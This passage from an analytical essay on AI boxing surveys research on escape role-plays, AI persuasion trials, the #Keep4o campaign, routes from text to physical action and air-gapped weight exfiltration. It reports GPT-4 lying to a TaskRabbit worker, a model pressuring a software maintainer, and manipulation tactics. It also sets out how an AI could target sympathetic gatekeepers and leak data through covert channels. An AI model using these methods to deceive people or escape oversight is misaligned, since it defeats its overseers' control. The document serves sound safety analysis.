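Few published AI-box games use a language model in either role, and the closest large experiment is set in a prison. In *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), language models played a prisoner and a guard in 2,000 conversations. In each conversation, the guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine. The prisoner's goal was either an extra hour in the yard or escape, and human readers judged whether the guard had agreed. The researchers dropped two of the five models because they so often failed to stay in their roles.

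| Model | Guard granted yard time | Guard allowed escape | Prisoner never tried to argue for escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65% | 3% | 91% |
| Command R | 51% | 5% | 68% |
| Orca 2 | 23% | 7% | 48% |

The guards rarely let a prisoner escape, but mainly because the prisoners seldom asked. Llama 3 tried in only about one escape conversation in eleven, and roughly a third of those attempts succeeded. When a guard did give in, it usually did so within the prisoner's first three messages. These were small open models from 2023 and 2024 with nothing at stake, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that the escape rate can be low because prisoners don't try hard, which may also explain some of the human gatekeepers' easy wins.

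In Freysa, a public contest in November 2024, a language model played the gatekeeper and guarded real money. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, reports that 195 people paid to send it a total of 482 messages, at up to $444 each, before one of them won a prize worth about $45,000. The winner tricked the model instead of convincing it, so the win would not have counted as an escape under Yudkowsky's rules.

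## Experiments on persuasion by AI through text

In the role-played games, a person played the AI. Researchers have since run controlled trials in which real language models try to persuade people through text, with thousands of participants instead of a handful. The participants rate a political opinion, answer a quiz, sign a petition or give away a little money. The trials are good evidence about how much influence text can have, but only indirect evidence about gatekeepers, because no participant has to decide whether to let an AI out.

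Most of the political trials follow the same plan. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to change their view, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats about something neutral or has no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that participants ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the model's side than they otherwise would have.

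### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the toughest comparison of AI with human persuaders so far. Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

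| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people's views by about 13 points. Of the participants who began by opposing the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments.

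The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the humans' effect. They also found no lasting effect on donations.

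Political opinions seldom have a right answer, so experiments on them cannot show how easily an AI can persuade people of something false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people, and paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion. Each question had two answers, and the persuader argued for the right or wrong one at random. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a human argued for it and 30% among people who took the quiz alone.

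Claude's advantage shrank by about one point with each question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later agreed with Claude less often, which did not happen with human persuaders. A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, found a clear advantage over humans only when the model argued for wrong answers. Both models are now well out of date.

Earlier results were more mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4, another obsolete model, was not significantly more persuasive than human debaters unless it had personal information about its opponent. With that information, the odds that the opponent came to agree more with its position were 82% higher than in debates between humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found conflicting results on whether models are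 more persuasive than people, with much of the variation due to differences in context. The trial with the debaters is better evidence about current systems because it used newer models and much stronger human opponents.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiment used models that are all out of date, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, but it was big enough to separate the possible causes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They found that:

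- a model trained with ten times as much computation was about 1.6 points more persuasive;
- personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average;
- instructions to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than storytelling or moral appeals did.

The small effect of personal information conflicts with the result of the GPT-4 debates. The larger experiment is better evidence, because the 82% from the debates was a very rough estimate, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%.

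The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most change the participant's mind, and sent that reply. This method, which someone without a large data centre could also use, raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model of the time.

The more persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A model that has to produce dozens of claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones. Readers are poor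 at noticing false claims. In the trial with the debaters, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

That trial also tested something close to a box restriction. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Narrowing the text channel therefore weakened the AI's persuasion, but the AI kept about 70% of its effect. Nobody has run the same test with an oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no".

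If an AI persuades people mainly with facts, operators who make it answer in a dry format are restricting the wrong thing. Filtering out manipulative language may not help much either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. One version was told to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, and the other was told not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

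On policy questions, 30% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 9% of the second's. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. But in a task about food supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way.

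### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper who comes to like an AI does harm only if they act on that feeling. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did after talking to an AI. They had models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro talk to 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, which participants could sign only by going to a separate website and entering their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

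The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but were the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign the petition. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

This suggests that an AI could more easily persuade a gatekeeper who already half wants to release it than a hostile one. Operators could reduce that risk by choosing gatekeepers with no sympathy for the AI's case, though gatekeepers may also grow sympathetic during the job. But signing a petition is easy and breaks no rule, so a 20-point effect on signing is weak evidence of how many people would break a rule.

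### Warnings and everyday conversation

Gatekeepers know that the AI may try to persuade them, and even a short warning makes people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a paragraph explaining that a chatbot can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who talked to GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, the warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Telling them which side the model would take did not help significantly more. A trained gatekeeper should resist persuasion better than someone who has read one paragraph, but about half of the effect remained after the warning.

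The participants in these experiments had all agreed to discuss a particular topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 Americans used it for several weeks. Some were given a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' views had moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale compared with those of people who had an ordinary assistant. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.49 points.

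The hidden persuasion had few chances to work. Four in ten participants never saw a mention of basic income, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. This only partly explains the limited effect, because people whose habits gave the assistant more chances to bring up basic income were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a full argument. Participants also rated the secretly persuasive assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

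This is more reassuring about ordinary users than about gatekeepers. A gatekeeper's job is to talk to the AI, often at length, and the AI's release is always a natural subject. That situation is more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of hints.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

People have also campaigned for a chatbot outside experiments. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, users who valued the old model's conversational tone and emotional responsiveness organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI (2026) says it brought the model back after feedback from some paying customers, who liked its warmth and wanted more time to adapt. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each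 day.

The campaign continued with *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition from that February that asked OpenAI to make the model open-source. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were making their own substitutes. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a proposal from that October. The proposal's author wanted only the model's weights, without the training data or methods, and compared this to asking for a finished dish without the recipe.

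Publishing an AI's weights would be the most complete way to release it. These users asked for that because they liked the model or relied on it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign and finds that about 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model and 13% a practical dependence on it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger collection and counts 6,262 posts, about 11% of the total, on petitions and other collective action.

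*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This can happen even if the model has no plan to survive. Customers also campaign for discontinued products that cannot talk, and in 1985 their protests got Coca-Cola to bring back its old recipe within three months. The campaigns to keep GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence that it was unusually manipulative, but good evidence that a small minority of attached users can delay a developer's decision. Those users won about six more months of access, though OpenAI had still not released the model's weights by October 2026.

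### One gatekeeper or millions of users

None of these trials tested whether a trained person would break a rule they had promised to keep. The quiz takers came closest, since they lost money by giving in and knew that their partner's advice might not help. But they were often unsure of the right answer, whereas a gatekeeper knows from the start that the answer is "no". The trials therefore can't be used to estimate how often a gatekeeper would give in. The effects faded over time, which is some reason to make gatekeepers wait before they act, as the role-played games also suggested.

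A public chatbot has many more chances to persuade someone. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of persuading any given person to do something harmful for it. If it tries to persuade n people and their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| People approached | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
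| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

Trials are too small to rule out low success rates. If researchers asked 19,000 people to break a rule and every one refused, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate of compliance was below about one in 6,300. At that rate, about 1,600 of ten million attempts would succeed.

However, most users could do little for an AI even if it persuaded them. If only one user in 10,000 has useful access, such as a password for the serving system, then ten million users include 1,000 who do. If the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of persuading each of them, its chance of persuading at least one is about 0.1%.

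Mass persuasion is also hard to hide. If one person in 10,000 reported the attempt, ten million attempts would produce about 1,000 reports, and the developer could then examine its records or shut the model down. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect it too, because the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

An AI that chose its targets could avoid much of this. Suppose it approached only 1,000 people who had useful access and already sympathised with it, and had a 1% chance of persuading each one. On average it would persuade ten, and at the same reporting rate there would be a 90% chance that nobody reported it. In the largest trial, personal information made arguments only slightly more persuasive, but it could be far more useful for deciding whom to approach. The targets need not be users. In 2026, a model put pressure on the maintainer of a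 real software project.

Developers can make this harder by treating everyone with sensitive access as a gatekeeper. An engineer who can copy the model's weights and uses the model every day to write code has the same power as a gatekeeper, but may never have been trained or even warned.

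## How text output becomes physical action

A message from an AI has no physical effect until a person or machine acts on it, which is why some people consider an AI without a body safer. A person can follow the AI's instructions or accept money to do a job for it. A computer can run a program the AI wrote or pass its commands to a robot. Ordinary commercial models already affect the physical world in all these ways, with very uneven success.

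### Following written instructions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of its kind, run in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The experiment tested whether language models help beginners learn laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

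Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher, and had to work out which materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants who could use AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%).

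This difference is not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

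Participants with a model did slightly better on easier measures. Of those with a model, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. They also tended to get further through the other tasks before getting stuck. Combining results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

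The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows better than text how to handle cells without contaminating them.

The trial is weak evidence about current systems because its models are more than a year out of date. Newer models should make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, but even a perfect written answer doesn't give a beginner hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

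The trial is also weak evidence about experts. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the reply, so the same text may help them much more. But the trial also made the task too easy, because it supplied the building, equipment and materials and let participants practise the steps separately. Even the nine people who finished did not show that they could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project alone.

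### People for hire

People who follow an AI's instructions usually want the result, but an AI that can pay can also hire people who don't share its aim and only want the money. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent gains all the physical abilities of the people it hires, such as driving cars and moving objects, and could commit physical crimes through them.

The best-known case comes from safety tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The model hired a human and lied to them, but it had a lot of help that retellings often leave out. According to *The TaskRabbit example* by ARC Evals, which ran the test, researchers told the model to hire someone and gave it a false name, a debit card with $250 on it, and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The model had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf.

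The model offered a worker $20 to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker opened the account within about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed giving it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that idea with a hint to ask the worker again.

The worker then asked, half jokingly, whether they were dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzles, but by the time the model had left a review and a tip, the last solution had expired, and the researcher stopped the test. The model came up with the lie itself, and it worked, but people supplied the plan, the identity and the money.

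RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for AI agents, opened in February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents can hire them for jobs such as deliveries and photographs. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that the site's creator built it in a day and a half. By July the company counted more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

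Far fewer people seem to have found work there. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 job advertisements that were publicly visible on one day in February. The advertisements had attracted more than 50,000 applications and offered a median of $25 per worker. The people or agents who posted them had marked only 37 as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads probably counts places for workers, since a single advertisement can offer hundreds and the 303 advertisements had 12,049 places between them.

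The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who spent two days on the site without earning any money. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Some jobs do get done. Semafor describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

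It is often unclear whether a person or an AI agent is hiring. About a third of the advertisements came through connections intended for software, but a person can use those too. Mehta and Deshkumar found a few accounts that looked like agents acting on their own, including a coding assistant that advertised parts of its work, but they could not rule out a person behind them. The marketplace therefore shows that software can recruit willing people cheaply, but it is much weaker evidence that AI agents are deciding to do so by themselves.

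### Shops and a café

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have tried a longer version of this arrangement, in which a model runs a business and people do the physical work.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers, while Andon Labs staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee. The model lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For about a day, it also wrote as if it were human and told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

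The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes newer models, better tools and a procedure that made the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weekly losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. People still delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. The model also couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

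Andon Labs then gave its agents more freedom. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the goods, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, but Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that it had made no profit by August 2026. That month Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people at Andon Labs told it to look up the attendance policy it had written months earlier. They reviewed the recommendation before acting on it.

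Another agent, Mona, has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also arranged electricity and internet service and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. However, it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

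By November the café was still losing money. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

| Business | Model | Work that people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Restocking | Lost money |
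| Office shops, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Delivery and restocking | Few weeks with losses |
| San Francisco shop | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Serving customers | No profit by August 2026 |
| Stockholm café | Google Gemini | Preparing and serving food | No profit by November 2026 |

The models running these businesses found people to stock shelves and make sandwiches, so lack of a body was not the main problem for any of them. They also lost track of earlier decisions and gave in too easily to customers, though newer models will probably do better at both. Andon Labs supplied the money, the lease and a legal employer, which an AI acting against its developer's wishes would have to get in secret. Everyone at the San Francisco shop is employed by Andon Labs, not Luna.

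### Orders that no one reads

A model's text can also have physical effects before any person reads it, because software can pick out commands in the text and run them outside a sandbox. If a model writes an order for 20 loaves in the right format, a bakery's computer can accept it, and a driver will deliver the bread like any other order.

The bakery's computer can check that the order is complete and that the account has permission to place it. Mona's order for 3,000 gloves would have passed both checks, but the computer cannot easily check whether an order makes sense. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a correctly formed request can still be wrong, and that a series of permitted requests can have a combined result that nobody would have permitted.

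A model that can do a task once may not do it reliably. If it gets the task right with probability p, and its failures are independent, it will succeed k times in a row with probability pᵏ. A model that gets 95% of its orders right would get 20 in a row right only about 36% of the time. A café can't recover spoiled tomatoes the way programmers can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file.

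### Robots and laboratories

An AI can operate some machines without human hands. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no robotics expertise to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The best Claude model at the time could not do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

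| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that both human teams completed |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | Under 10 minutes |

The tasks included connecting to the robot dog's camera and laser distance sensor. Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but without enough control to bring it back. People steering by hand managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct their next push. The human teams' programs also failed, although a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked.

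Ilie and colleagues note that Anthropic had made no special effort to make its models better at robotics. The progress came from general improvements, so a developer could give a model physical skills without intending to. The experiment did not test whether the models could control a robot's individual joints, a harder problem that the manufacturer's software handled.

Laboratory equipment suits language models better, since much of it already follows written commands and works in a controlled space. In August 2026, Anthropic released an early version of its Model Hardware Standard to selected laboratories and manufacturers. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) describes the aim as equipment that works together under AI control, such as microscopes that search for a molecule day and night.

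The standard gives every device a similar set of simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. A file describes what the device can do, lists facts about it, such as the weight of a robot arm, and sets the safety limits that the system will enforce. This lets an agent operate a device it has never encountered. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the controls. It then wrote a program that aligned the laser with a single command.

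Early users at Carnegie Mellon University reported that experiments testing different doses ran about three times faster when an agent coordinated a robot arm and several instruments. QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, reported that an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to the correct frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Anthropic published these results to introduce its own product, and they concern narrow tasks in well-equipped laboratories. They are good evidence that a model can run such equipment, but not that it can do so unsupervised. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated errors as software bugs when the cause was foam in the samples, and the researchers had to correct it.

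Hong and colleagues say the results of their trial with beginners may not apply to models connected to tools such as liquid-handling robots. Some of the participants' difficulties came from doing delicate work by hand. A robot that handles liquids accurately would remove part of that difficulty, but the user would still need access to one.

### How developers connected their models

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it resembled the classic text-only box in that it could not look anything up or run a program, so a person had to carry out whatever it suggested.

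OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023, explaining that a model's training data go out of date and that a model could only produce text, which another process had to act on. Plug-ins let ChatGPT fetch current information, do calculations and use other companies' services, including grocery delivery. At first, the browsing plug-in could read web pages but not submit forms, and the code plug-in ran programs in a sandbox without internet access.

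In October 2024 Anthropic introduced "computer use", which let Claude view screenshots, move the pointer and type. Zhu and Cai explain that this is useful because many programs offer no direct connection for other software, and a model that can use a mouse and keyboard can operate them without one. It can also press almost any button that a person can, including the one that submits a form. Anthropic warned that the feature was experimental and made mistakes.

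OpenAI followed in January 2025 with a similar agent. It completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary desktop programs, compared with 72.4% for people in the original study. OpenAI called the agent too unreliable for automating a computer's operating system and recommended human oversight. Models have become much better since then, but developers gave them these abilities before they could use them reliably, and relied on users to catch the mistakes.

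Coding agents took this further in 2025. A user could hand over a whole task, leave the agent to write and run programs, and come back later to review the result. When Anthropic set up its office shop, it wrote that the economic usefulness of models depends on their working for days or weeks without human help. *Anthropic’s Claude Code and Cowork can control your computer* (Weatherbed, 2026) reported that by March 2026 Claude could also operate a user's own Mac after asking permission.

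In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, so that developers would not have to write new code for each combination of model and tool. An agent can use the same protocol to search a database, hire someone on RentAHuman or operate laboratory equipment through the Model Hardware Standard. Anyone who runs an agent that supports the protocol can therefore enable it to act in the physical world by changing its settings.

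Developers took each of these steps to make their models more useful, and nobody had to argue for letting an AI out of a box. Zhu and Cai conclude that there is stronger evidence that models are gaining means of action than that anyone can verify how models use them. In several tests during 2026, models with these tools reached real outside systems.

### What still slows physical action

Physical skill is still an obstacle, but a smaller one than it was. A model that lacks it can hire a skilled person or use a machine with the skill built in. Neither works well for jobs that are both delicate and unfamiliar, because machines are best at repeated procedures and a skilled worker is more likely to understand what the job is for.

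The need for materials is harder to avoid. In every experiment described here, people supplied the initial materials or money, from the cells in the biology laboratory to the $100,000 for Luna's shop. An agent with money can order eggs or napkins from almost anyone, but a supplier of dangerous goods can ask for a licence and a verifiable address. These checks help only if suppliers carry them out.

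Physical processes also take time, however fast the AI thinks. Human cells take days to multiply, and delivery vans get stuck in traffic. In the GPT-4 test, the last CAPTCHA probably expired during the wait for a human. These delays give people a chance to notice a harmful plan and stop it, but only if someone is watching. An agent can also run many slow processes at once.

Other people's consent is the least predictable obstacle. Workers can refuse a harmful job only if they recognise what is wrong with it. On RentAHuman they see a description of the task but not its purpose, and the site listed the poster as human in 300 of the 303 advertisements. Someone who would never help with a burglary might photograph a building's entrance for $10. An AI could divide a harmful project into many jobs like that, as human criminals already do.

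The marketplace could screen for some of this. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 advertisements for abuses such as impersonation and getting past login checks, with one false alarm. The site had no such screening at the time. Mehta and Deshkumar had already classified these advertisements when they wrote the rules, so the rules would probably miss more in a new set, especially if the posters knew about them. The rules would also miss a job that looks innocent by itself.

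Developers can act earlier by treating the ability to pay people as a kind of actuator. An agent that can hire a courier can move objects, even if its sandbox has no connection to any machine. Anthropic withheld the means of payment from the model in its office shops. This restriction would be a nuisance for a business that makes hundreds of purchases a day, and Zhu and Cai warn that people asked to approve too many requests may start to approve them without thinking.

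## Air gaps and limits on outgoing data

Every route from text to physical action begins when data leave a computer. Operators can try to prevent this by isolating the computer completely, or they can let data out so slowly that a thief would need years to copy a model's weights. Armies and nuclear plants have used isolated computers for decades, so people have far more practical experience with this part of boxing than with most others.

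### What physical isolation involves

Even if a computer has no network connection, anyone in the room can copy its files onto a memory stick, so operators also have to control the room, the people and the equipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could do this in a data centre. AI companies and former government security officials helped draft it.

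Their design puts the weights in a "weight enclave", a small group of machines inside a larger isolated network:

- Neither the enclave nor the larger network has any connection to outside networks.
- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them.
- Shielding blocks radio signals, and special power equipment stops anyone from learning what the machines are doing by measuring the electricity they draw.
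- Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.
- Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted drives.

Some isolated sites also use a one-way data link, or data diode. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. A power station can use one to send out turbine readings without letting outsiders send commands in. A data diode is less useful for an oracle, because questions have to go in and answers have to come out. Two one-way links would let operators inspect each direction separately, but together they would carry a conversation just as an ordinary cable does.

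### Drives and the people who carry them

The best-known attack across an air gap used Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, whose control computers had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, and it first infected Iranian companies that worked on industrial equipment, so their staff may have unknowingly carried it into the plant. Press reports in 2019 said that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get an early version inside. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and it probably ruined about 1,000 of them.

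Stuxnet crossed an air gap inwards, but people have also carried data out across air gaps, which is what an AI box has to prevent. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network separate from the public internet. She took them out of a secure room on a rewritable disc labelled as Lady Gaga's music.

Portable media can also move data quickly. Someone who carries a one-terabyte drive in a shirt pocket on a ten-minute walk to the car park moves about 13 billion bits per second. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious software that attackers had built for isolated networks and found that all of them used USB drives.

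An air gap therefore depends on people, much as the classic box does. A technician who is allowed to carry drives in and out is a kind of gatekeeper. If two people must be present, an AI would have to persuade both of them or get something past both.

### Heat, sound, light and radio

Computers also give off unintended signals. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Telephone noticed that an encryption machine they had supplied to the US Army, which nobody had tampered with, caused spikes on an instrument across the room. To convince the army that this mattered, they recorded the machine's signals from a building about 25 metres away and recovered roughly three-quarters of the secret text.

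In more recent experiments, researchers installed a program designed to leak data on an isolated computer. A group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has published dozens of these demonstrations. The table gives approximate results from some well-known experiments by this group and others, and the time each channel would need to send 1,000 words (about 6,000 characters, or 48,000 bits).

| Signal | Rate | Range | Time for 1,000 words |
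|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Up to 8 bits per hour | 40 centimetres | 250 days |
| Sound | 20 bits per second | 20 metres | 40 minutes |
| Radio | 1,000 bits per second | A few metres | 48 seconds |
| Light | 4,000 bits per second | Clear line of sight | 12 seconds |

These results required a program already running on the isolated computer and a suitable receiver close by, such as a phone or a light sensor. The researchers arranged both, but few spies would have both. A boxed AI could supply the program but would still need the receiver.

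Operators can remove many of these channels with simple measures such as banning phones, moving the machines away from outside walls and shielding the room. But slowly changing magnetic fields pass through an ordinary Faraday cage, and one of the Ben-Gurion experiments used them to send about 40 bits per second over roughly a metre. Lampson's theory of covert channels predicts leftover leaks of this kind.

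### A terabyte and a thousand words

The harm a slow leak can do depends on the size of what is leaking. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, and leave through a channel that carries 1,000 bits per second:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8,000,000,000 seconds, or about 250 years.

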